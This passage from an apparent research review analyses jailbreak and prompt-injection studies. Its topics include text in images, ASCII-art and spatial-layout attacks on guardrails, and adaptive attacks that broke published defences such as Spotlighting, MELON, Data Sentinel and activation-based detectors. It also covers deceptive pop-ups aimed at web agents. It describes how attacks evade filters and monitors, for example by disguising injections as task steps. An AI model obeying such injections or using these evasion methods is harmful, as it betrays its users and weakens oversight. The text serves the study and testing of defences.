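A model that adopts the answer 60% of the time from an image and 40% of the time from text has G = 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 on one dataset and 22.6 on the other, so it adopted the answer considerably more often from the image. GPT-4o scored 9.8 and −14.7, and both LLaVA models adopted the answer more often from text on both datasets. Images therefore have no consistent advantage over text, even on harmless questions.

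The April results may differ from these later ones partly because the April study lacked a control. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an unrelated image to a request changes how readily a model refuses, even when the prompt tells it to ignore the image. In Li and colleagues' data, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of typed harmful requests with no image and 95.6% with a blank one. The April study tested its typed prompts without an image, so some of the drop in success could come from the presence of any image. Testing those prompts with a blank image would have separated this effect from the effect of writing the instruction inside the image.

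The quality of the answers may differ too. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models often answer less accurately when they receive text as an image, mainly because they reason less before answering, not because they misread the text. That would be a kind of jailbreak tax, though the April study's scoring would be too broad to detect most of it.

### What embedding distance explains

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a property of an image that would predict its success. They used two embedding models, which turn pictures and texts into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to a text with the same meaning. If i is the vector for an image and t the vector for the typed prompt, both scaled to length 1, the distance between them is

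d = |i − t| = √(2 − 2 cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the vectors. For i = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.4, −0.8) and d = √0.8 = 0.89.

As the font grew from 6 to 28 pixels, the average distance measured by JinaCLIP, one of two embedding models, fell from 1.265 to 1.090, and attack success mostly rose. The correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 across the four target models and both embedding models.

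Each correlation uses only twelve points, one for each font size, each averaged over 1,000 prompts. The correlations show that font sizes with a smaller average distance tended to have a higher success rate. They can't show which individual prompts will succeed, or that a smaller distance causes success. Larger text is easier to read, and that alone could reduce the distance and help the attack.

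Most of the pattern comes from the two smallest fonts. Without them, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral, 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Claude. Ten points are too few for precise values, but Claude's positive correlation means that it complied more often with images further from the prompt. Distance also doesn't explain the differences between types of prompt. GPTFuzz images had the smallest average distance, yet none succeeded on GPT-4o. Images of prompts from TAP, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, were further away and succeeded 38.4% of the time.

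An experiment that changes the distance is better evidence about cause. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, started from the same correlations and then optimised small pixel changes to bring distorted images closer to their typed prompts. They did this with four embedding models and no access to the target models. For each distortion, they chose 50 prompts that had succeeded as typed text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed as distorted images on both. They also sorted the failures by type to see whether the changes made the text more legible or made the models refuse less. The most informative cases were:

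| Model and distortion | Success, before → after | Change in the failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 6-pixel text | 0% → 2% | Unreadable 35 → 10, refused 10 → 28 |
| Claude, heavy blur | 0% → 28% | Empty responses 39 → 14 |
| Claude, 90-degree rotation | 0% → 22% | Refused 27 → 19, empty 13 → 8 |
| Mistral, blur with noise and low contrast | 86% → 74% | Refused 1 → 7 |

The pixel changes helped GPT-4o read the requests in 6-pixel text, but it then refused most of them. In the notation used for ciphers, u rose sharply but c stayed close to zero. Claude's gain on heavily blurred text came mainly from legibility. On rotated text, Claude also refused less often, which suggests that the changes can weaken refusals too. The drop on Mistral shows that a smaller distance can also lead to more refusals. Attack success on Qwen3-VL also fell by 12 points under the same distortion.

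The experiment does not isolate distance as the cause. Balakrishnan and Mendapara selected prompts that had failed on GPT-4o and Claude, so a few would probably have succeeded on a second attempt. They also report no comparison with random pixel changes of the same size, which would show whether moving closer to the prompt matters or whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Their results support treating legibility and refusal as separate steps and show that distance alone determines neither.

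### Words in photographs, videos and sound

Text in an image can also change a model's answer to an ordinary question. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) printed instructions on photographs and counted an attack as successful only when the model's answer exactly matched the word they had chosen. Larger and more opaque text generally worked better, though some LLaVA models almost never followed the instructions.

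Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) extended this to video with sound in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. For each question about a video, they picked a wrong answer at random and added a synthetic voice that stated it, without changing the picture. The attack succeeded if the model gave that wrong answer, which a program checked by matching the text. The test did not involve refusals, so its success rates measure misdirection and are not comparable with those for jailbreaks.

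On WorldSense, a multiple-choice test about videos, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the target answer by mistake 9.53% of the time without any attack. The added speech raised that rate to 43.41%, an increase of about 34 percentage points, and the model's accuracy fell from 69.27% to 37.22%.

The effect depended heavily on the test. On MMA-Bench, where the voice named one of 49 kinds of object, the attack's success rate against the same model on questions about the picture rose only from 0.15% to 0.76%. Unrelated speech and random noise had little effect on the two models that Chen and Ghadiyaram checked, which shows that the content of the speech mattered. PandaGPT, an older model, was barely affected, probably because it understands speech poorly.

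Chen and Ghadiyaram also delivered the wrong answer in typed text and as writing on the screen. The success rates on WorldSense were:

| Model | Typed text | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

Here too, the strongest route depended on the model, with typed text strongest on two models and on-screen text on the other two. Speech and on-screen text can reinforce each other when they give the same wrong answer. On MMA-Bench questions about the picture, the two together succeeded 83.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, compared with 24.3% for speech alone and 50.3% for on-screen text alone. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, adding speech to on-screen text made no difference on these questions.

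The same method can mislead a model that moderates content. When Chen and Ghadiyaram added a voice that called harmful videos safe, the share of those videos that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged fell from 26.2% to 8.0%. The voice also made the model flag fewer harmless videos, so it pushed the model towards answering "harmless" whether or not a video was harmful.

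## Why do models and filters misread text laid out in two dimensions?

An attacker can also hide a message in ordinary typed text, without a picture or cipher, through the position of the characters on the page. A person can follow a column or a diagonal, but a language model or text guardrail receives the page as a single sequence, produced by a step called serialisation.

### From page to sequence

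Suppose a page is 40 characters wide and a program reads it row by row. The character in row r and column c gets the position

40 × (r − 1) + c.

In a grid 40 characters wide, read row by row, the character in row 3, column 7 is number 87 in the sequence. The character to its right is number 88 and the one beneath it is number 127, so characters that touch vertically on the page are 40 positions apart in the sequence. The word "rice" fills 4 consecutive positions when written across the page, but spans 121 positions when written down a column, with 117 other characters between its letters.

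Tokenisation disturbs the alignment further. A tokeniser merges common runs of characters, so one row of 40 characters might become 8 tokens and the next row 15. The number of tokens between a character and the one beneath it therefore varies from row to row. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) gives the example of a vertical line drawn with one stroke per row. The text beside the stroke differs in each row, so the surrounding tokens differ too, and a model may not detect that the strokes line up.

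Small changes in spacing can therefore change how a model reads a page. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which quarter of a grid of dots contained an X. Accuracy improved when they removed the spaces between the dots, which let OpenAI's tokeniser pack up to 32 dots into one token.

They also hid single words in grids of letters and asked the models for the coordinates. The models did best on words written left to right and worst on those written bottom to top. On small grids, Claude scored 95% for three-letter words, but on the largest grids every model scored close to zero. The Claude models still claimed to have found the word almost every time.

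### Relations that become implicit

Serialisation keeps every entry in a layout but makes relations such as "in the same column" implicit, so the model has to reconstruct them. Anyone who knows that the page is 40 characters wide can work out that position 127 is row 4, column 7, because 127 = 3 × 40 + 7. *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of this reconstruction "serialization friction".

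Researchers trained a language model to swap the rows and columns of matrices written as text, and a related model with a vision encoder to do the same from images. As the matrices grew from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20, the share of fully correct answers fell from 92.7% to 0.8% with text. With images, it was still 90.8% at the largest size. The same pattern appeared in Conway's Game of Life, where the next state of each cell depends on its neighbours. Accuracy with text fell from 86.5% on a 4 × 4 grid to 46.6% on an 8 × 8 grid, while accuracy with images stayed above 99.7%.

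The second model also had a vision encoder, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. But an image helped only when it preserved the layout. When Lo and colleagues flattened the matrices into running text and presented that text as an image, accuracy was lower than with typed text.

Spelling out the relations also helps. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) compared mazes drawn as character grids with the same mazes written as lists of connected cells. With prompts that encouraged reasoning, three of the four models did substantially better on the lists.

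### Words drawn in characters

ASCII art is made of typed characters, which can be arranged to form the large letters of a word. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack called ArtPrompt. The attacker finds the word that triggers a refusal, replaces it with an ASCII drawing of the word, and leaves the rest of the request in plain text. For example, if a model refuses to give recipes, the attacker might ask how to bake something and draw "cake" separately.

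The target models could hardly read such drawings. GPT-4, the best of those tested, identified 25.19% of single characters and 3.26% of sequences of two to four. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report that the attack worked on all five target models, and explain that a model can often infer the missing word from the rest of the request. For example, few words other than foods would fit in a question about baking.

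A year later, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ArtPerception*, tried to make the drawings easier for each model to read. They first tested four small open models on sequences of random letters in 20 fonts. Llama 3 8B read between 0% and 64.5% of the sequences correctly, depending on the font. Telling it one of the letters raised the best result to 73.5%. They then tried each of 160 harmful requests once on each model, using that model's best settings. They counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest harmfulness score.

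| Model | ArtPrompt | ArtPerception, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 26.9% | 29.4% |

The improvement is large only on Llama 3. On the other models it is two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test of 160 requests. Even on Llama 3, much of the improvement came from choosing better words to draw. When Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that picked those words with a simpler rule, success fell from 30% to 16.25%.

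The settings chosen for Llama 3 also worked on commercial models, with success rates of 41.25% on GPT-4o, 25% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 61.25% on DeepSeek-V3. None of the five defences tested stopped the attack. Llama Guard, Meta's open guardrail model, cut the success rate to 14.38% on Llama 3 but only to 36.88% on GPT-4o.

### How well newer models read ASCII art

These attacks seem hard to reconcile with how poorly models read ASCII art in the latest test. Chong tested whether ASCII art could serve as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that separates people from programs. He drew random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 fonts and gave them to models from 2025 as text and as images. GPT-5.2 got none of them fully right in either form. With partial credit for similar strings, it scored 12.5% from text and 28.2% from images. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 39.4% from text and 55.5%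 from images.

Long random strings are hard to score well on when answers must match exactly, because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model reads each character correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would get a four-letter word right 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time and an 11-character string only 0.8¹¹ = 9% of the time. The model also can't use context to guess characters in a random string.

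The study has other weaknesses. Its main tests used the models' default reasoning settings, although GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also failed a single simple example at their highest settings. The study did not measure a human score for comparison. The paper gives the number of samples as 500 in one place and 250 in another, and the only exact-match rate above zero, 0.16% for Gemini 3 Flash on images, is not a whole number of successes out of either total. Chong expects that developers could train models to solve such puzzles.

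Models do much better when they only have to pick a drawing's description from a list. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave models four descriptions of each ASCII picture to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 75.6% when given the pictures as text. The newer GPT-5-mini scored only 61.4% with text but 77.3% with images. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) also found that language models recognise some drawings from text alone, and that their accuracy depends on the drawing's length.

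| Test | Task | Result from text |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Read one character | GPT-4: 25.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Read two to four characters | GPT-4: 3.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Read 4 to 10 random letters in the best font | Llama 3 8B: 64.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Choose one of four descriptions | GPT-4o: 75.6% |
| Chong | Read 7 to 15 random characters | GPT-5.2: 0% |

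A high score doesn't always mean that a model recognised the shape. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) found that, on an older set of ASCII words, models working from text alone failed every example that required visual reading. Their correct answers came from drawings made from the word's own letters, which a model can identify without recognising any shape.

### One reader that succeeds and one that fails

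Like a cipher, an attack through layout needs one component that can recover the message and another that cannot.

An attack that draws a word in ASCII art works only if the target model recovers the message while its refusal training or an input filter misses it. The model only has to identify one common word, helped by the surrounding sentence and perhaps by a favourable font or a clue. A model that scores 0% on long random strings could still do this.

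Yang and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared eight combinations of font and prompt on Llama 3 8B. Attacks succeeded more often when the model read the drawn text better, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 depending on how they measured reading. But they found no statistically detectable relationship between how well the model read the text and whether it answered at all. The drawing may prevent a refusal whether or not the model understands the request, while the model must understand the request to give a harmful answer. Eight settings on one model are too few to establish this.

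When the attacker hides the model's output rather than its input, the model doesn't have to read a layout, because the user can tell it in plain text what to write and how to arrange it. A person reads the finished page, and only the guardrail has to fail to detect the message. A model that fails all of Chong's puzzles could therefore still be used in such an attack.

### SpatialJB and output guardrails

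*SpatialJB* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents an attack of this kind. The user shows the model a few examples and asks it to place the words of a message at set positions within harmless filler text. Most of the paper's six variants place the words along a line or at fixed points on the page.

Mou and colleagues illustrated the effect by comparing an insulting sentence written normally with a rearranged version. The semantic similarity between the words, measured in an embedding space, fell from 0.9419 to 0.5846. This is a single example, and the rearranged version also surrounds the insult with praise. Adding unrelated words would probably lower the similarity in ordinary running text too.

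The main tests covered five guardrails (Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API, WildGuard and HarmAug) and seven models from six companies. The prompts came from four collections of hateful or offensive text. The models had to repeat a statement in one task and produce a summary in the other. The ranges below cover all the models and layouts, and the last column also covers all the guardrails.

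| Task | Success without a guardrail | Success with a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 62.7–100% | 57.0–96.1% |
| Summary | 47.0–76.3% | 42.8–71.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 shows the guardrails' effect most clearly because it completed the repetition task every time without one. With a guardrail in place, 78.3% to 95.8% of the attacks still succeeded, so the guardrails stopped at most about a fifth of them.

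With OpenAI's guardrail in place, the repetition attack succeeded on Claude between 57.3% and 77.3% of the time, and the success rate on the summary task was no higher than 71.2% for any model. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that success is "consistently" above 75% even against guardrails such as OpenAI's.

### What counts as success

The scoring program uses the layout the attacker asked for to find the hidden message, then checks it for prohibited content. The attack succeeds if the message is harmful and the guardrail classifies the whole page as benign. The success rate therefore measures how often someone who knows where to look can extract a harmful message that the guardrail missed. People checked 3% of the results and mostly agreed with the program.

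In the repetition task, the user supplies the hateful statement and gets it back in another arrangement. This is a failure for a service that promises to keep hate speech out of its output, and the text could cause harm if someone published it. But the user learns nothing new, so the result is weak evidence about requests for dangerous knowledge. Answers to those requests are usually longer. With ten filler words for each hidden word, a 300-word answer would run to 3,300 words, and the model would have to arrange them all correctly.

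A smaller experiment comes closer to that case because its harmful content came from a model. Mou and colleagues took 521 harmful outputs produced with an existing jailbreak, FlipAttack, and applied SpatialJB to them. They report that 415 of these (79.65%) went from detectable by Llama Guard to classified as safe. The figure measures evasion of one guardrail, not how accurate or usable the rearranged answers were.

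It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the layout. One of the six variants mixes in words from other languages instead of relying on a fixed position, and it worked about as well as the others. On Claude, adding an instruction to keep the text positive raised success from 68% to 86.8%. Both results suggest that the filler accounts for part of the effect. The experiment needs a control that puts the same hidden words and filler in ordinary paragraphs, and none of the five rival attacks tested does this.

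### The proof and its assumption

Mou and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation in two steps. They first show, correctly, that a character's neighbours on the page differ from its neighbours in the sequence, since a character in the middle of a page touches eight others but has only two neighbours in the sequence. They then conclude that serialisation loses visual proximity "irreversibly". That is too strong when the line breaks survive, because their own defence depends on using those breaks to rebuild the page.

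The second step is the claim that the attention between two tokens shrinks exponentially with the distance d between them. The proof assumes this decay rather than deriving it from how transformers work. It uses a factor ψ(d) proportional to e^(−αd), with α positive, and describes it as a standard bias towards nearby tokens. The effect of distance depends on α, for which the proof gives no value. Moving a token from 1 position away to 40 would cut its attention by 98% at α = 0.1, but by only 4% at α = 0.001.

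The conclusion doesn't follow even from that assumption. In the formula as printed, a token with relevance score s gets the weight

exp(s × ψ(d)),

before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. As d grows, ψ(d) approaches 0 and the weight approaches exp(0) = 1, not 0. Take s = 3 and ψ(d) = e^(−0.1d). The weight is about 15.1 at distance 1, 1.06 at distance 40 and 1.00 at distance 80. It falls by about 5% between 40 and 80, where exponential decay would divide it by 55. A distant token loses its advantage over irrelevant ones in this formula, but it doesn't disappear.

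These guardrails missed many rearranged messages in the experiments, and that result does not depend on the proof. However, the proof does not establish that transformer guardrails must miss such messages.

### SpatialD

Mou and colleagues propose SpatialD, a defence that reverses the serialisation by using line breaks to rebuild the model's output as a grid. It reads the words at five sets of positions and joins each set into a line of text. Llama Guard then checks each line separately, and the system blocks the whole output if any line looks harmful.

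They tested it on five commercial models with prompts from JailBench, a Chinese safety benchmark. Averaged over the models, it stopped between 77% and 90.5% of attacks, depending on the layout. Results for individual models and layouts ranged from 65% to 95%. So Llama Guard can recognise many of these messages once their words are next to each other, which suggests that the arrangement and filler hid them more than the wording did.

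The test was small. Every published rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 attempts for each model and layout. With 40 attempts, an observed rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 78%.

SpatialD also had an advantage in the test because its five reading patterns match five of the six attack variants. The test left out the sixth, which has no fixed positions to read. The test is therefore static. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that protection may drop when the harmful words are placed elsewhere, which an attacker could easily do.

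The evaluation does not report a false-positive rate, although running five checks per output could raise it. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless lines, and its errors were independent, the five checks would block 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of harmless outputs. The real rate could be higher, because words taken from one column of an ordinary page form an odd string, which Llama Guard may not have been trained to judge.

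## Why did defences that reported near-zero attack success fail under adaptive testing?

The test of SpatialD was static, as were the tests of many other published defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of these defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original tests, using attacks tailored to each one's design. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller companies, released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026.

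### Proposing and scoring

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, and uses the best ones to propose more. The study used four versions of this loop.

The gradient version was GCG, which the researchers ran against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training writes a candidate attack, receives the system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions per sample, for a total of 160 exchanges, and updated the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They also gave the model the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

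In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier candidates, eight at a time, for up to 800 queries per scenario. A program keeps a varied pool of the best candidates so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. Success or failure alone would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the researchers gave the program the system's output, a rating from 1 to 10 by another model, and, when attacking filters, the filter's confidence.

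In the fourth version, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they wrote injections by hand and watched the agent respond.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with whichever method they expected to work best, rather than running every method against every defence. They tested most of the prompt injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, calendars and travel bookings, and the jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

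### Four assumptions about the attacker

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Their developers assumed that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. The search attack found injections that presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task, so reminding the model of the task did not help. Attack success rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to above 95% with the search attack. The third defence, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time.

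Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models on examples of attacks, in the expectation that the protection will extend to new ones. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attack had a reported success rate of 2%, while the search attack reached 96%. *Claudini* also broke MetaSecAlign. Most of the successful reinforcement-learning attacks on these defences imitated instructions from the system itself.

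Researchers had seen the same failure in image classifiers. Training on perturbations generated in advance gave little protection against new ones. Training helped only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained, and even then it protected only against the kinds of attack they generated.

Four of the defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks, so they depend on malicious text looking different from ordinary text. The search attack found injections that read like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch these would also flag many genuine notes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

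The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text being inspected. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably overridden that instruction, so the system flags the text. A reinforcement learning attack found text that redefined the task without telling the model to abandon it. The detector still repeated the key, and the target model carried out the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

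The attack on Data Sentinel scored badly at first. Midway through training, it partly succeeded a few times and then improved quickly. Stopping the evaluation early would have made the defence look secure.

MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending the same email, the material must have prompted it, and MELON raises an alarm. MELON therefore catches only injections that take effect in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. When given a full description of the defence, it produced instructions that applied in only one of the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

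### How much the underlying model matters

Nasr and colleagues also published results for several defences on different models. The table gives rounded figures for eight setups on AgentDojo. The second column shows the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
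|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

Some of the near-zero results had little to do with the defence. Spotlighting barely affected the fixed attack on Gemini, which still succeeded 28% of the time. The 1% figure comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model on which the fixed attack worked only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, so any defence would have had a 0% attack success rate. The search attack broke the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

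The adaptive results also depend on the model. The attack success rate against Spotlighting was more than 95% on three of the four models tested, but only 47% on GPT-5 Mini, where it was 75% without a defence. Spotlighting may really protect GPT-5 Mini, although each scenario had only one search and results varied a lot between searches. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not try it.

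PIGuard gave the most protection on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. With PromptGuard, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without it, so Nasr and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness. PromptGuard also stopped very few attacks.

The researchers warn that success rates may not be comparable across the twelve defences, because they followed each original paper's test where they could. An attack on StruQ, for example, only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while an AgentDojo attack had to trigger an action. The twelve defences are also not a random sample. The AgentDojo tests left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their design would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen scenarios.

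Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes an approach that needs fewer resources, in which AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read a defence's source code, find its hidden prompts and write attacks tailored to it. This raised attack success by up to 50–60% against the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT.

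### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with the search attack on the 29 scenarios both covered. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries. But this compares the combined results of up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

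Entrants succeeded in every scenario, but most of their submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning failed. Without a defence, 11.1% succeeded, compared with 0.4% with MELON. MELON therefore seems to have stopped most attempts, although entrants found 69 successful injections against it across all the models.

The percentage of submissions that succeed is an unreliable measure of a defence, because it depends on who entered and how often they submitted. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. This increase is more likely due to differences between the entrants than to Spotlighting weakening the model.

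### Adding detection to the attacker's objective

Carlini and Wagner broke detectors of adversarial images by treating the classifier and the detector as one function. An attacker on a language model can do something similar by adding a detection penalty to the loss that GCG minimises.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the combined objective. Let L(δ) be the usual loss, which is low when the model is likely to begin with a compliant opening, and let D(δ) be a number that falls as the input looks more harmless to the detector. The attacker minimises

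(1 − λ) × L(δ) + λ × D(δ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much evasion counts.

Suppose a model refuses to give recipes, a detector checks for attempts to bypass the refusal, and an attacker is choosing among three suffixes. The last three columns show the combined loss.

| Suffix | L | D | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8.0 | **0.50** | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.90 | **1.01** | 1.89 |
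| C | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.00 | 5.41 | **0.69** |

With λ = 0, the attacker picks A, which gives the compliant opening a probability of e^(−0.5) = 61% but is easy to detect. With λ = 0.1, the attacker picks B, which lowers that probability to 41% but is much harder to detect. With λ = 0.9, the penalty is too strong, so the attacker picks C, which would almost certainly evade the detector but gives the opening a probability of only 0.2%.

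The form of D depends on the detector. HiddenDetect, for example, compares a prompt's activations in certain layers with a refusal direction and flags the prompt when they are too similar. Here, D is the sum of those similarities. The attacker can lower this sum while the rest of the network, which the detector does not monitor, still processes the harmful request.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked four such detectors with full access to the model and the detector. They set each detector to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. To score an attack, they multiplied its success rate by the share of attack prompts that the detector missed. Against HiddenDetect on Llama 2 7B, the score was 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.78. The average score across the four detectors was 0.60 on Llama 2 and 0.88 on Vicuna 7B, where the detectors missed every attack prompt.

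The paper's own detector, MTK, did much better, with scores of 0.17 and 0.13. At each layer of the model, MTK sorts a bank of reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to move between harmful and harmless neighbours. MTK flags prompts whose sequence of ranks is unusual.

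The scores for MTK may be too low, because multiplying the jailbreak rate by the rate of escaping detection assumes that the two are independent. On Llama 2, 72% of attack prompts jailbroke the model and 24% escaped detection, which gives a score of 17%. If every prompt that escaped detection also jailbroke the model, the true figure would be 24%.

A more serious doubt is that the attack may have been too weak. Ranks change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and the attacker had to optimise a substitute based on distances. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues present this as a strength of MTK, but the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had also looked robust because their gradients were useless. The search and reinforcement-learning attacks of Nasr and colleagues need no gradient, only a score, which MTK produces for every prompt. The evaluation included no such attack. MTK's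 own developers carried it out, using two models from 2023, and they concede that a stronger attack might keep a prompt among harmless neighbours at every layer.

### Web agents and deceptive pop-ups

Researchers have since applied adaptive testing to agents that browse the web. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied pop-ups that lead an agent away from its user's task. They tested a computer-use agent, which receives only a screenshot and clicks on coordinates, and a browser-use agent, which also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

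Earlier tests used pop-ups that openly stated a malicious instruction. In the AdaptiveVPI benchmark, the pop-up looks like an ordinary security check, sign-in prompt or permission request. The harm comes from where its button leads, which the screenshot doesn't show. The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes (downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in form and granting a permission), which gives 180 pages for each type of agent and 360 in all. It uses local copies of the websites and harmless files.

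The researchers tested each defence first with fixed pages and then with adapted ones. For each page and defence, a language model received a description of the defence and its feedback. The model had at most ten rounds to change the pop-up's wording and some background settings, but it could not change the harmful outcome. The researchers then ran the selected page three more times. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action before the defence intervened. The last row averages all the defences, including those not shown.

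| Defence | Browser-use agent: fixed → adapted | Computer-use agent: fixed → adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% (fixed only) | 92.0% (fixed only) |
| WARD-2B (reads the page) | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (reads the screenshot) | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense (adds examples to the prompt) | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
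| Average of 11 and 10 defences | 81.4% → 92.0% | 78.2% → 91.9% |

Adaptation explains less of the average attack success of about 92% than it appears to, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. WARD-2B is the clearest example. It cut success to zero on both types of agent against older pop-ups that stated the malicious instruction. The new fixed pages got past it about 90% of the time because they used a new style of attack, even though nobody had adapted them to it.

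Adaptive attacks made the most difference against SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders around the browser-use agent's pages triggered this check. The low attack success rate on fixed pages was therefore largely due to the pages' appearance, which an attacker could alter by changing the background.

Some of the increase must have come from the adapted pop-ups being more persuasive to the agent, rather than from evading a defence. Three of the detectors raised no alarms on the fixed pages, yet attack success against them still rose by four to seven points. Testing the adapted pages on an undefended Qwen agent would have shown how much of the increase against the other defences had the same cause.

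DeAction and In-Context Defense still worked to some extent where their design addressed the harmful action directly. DeAction checks whether an action fits the user's task, and with this check the browser-use agent completed the harmful action on permission pages only 43.3% of the time. But DeAction also raised a false alarm in 43 of that agent's 60 runs on harmless pages.

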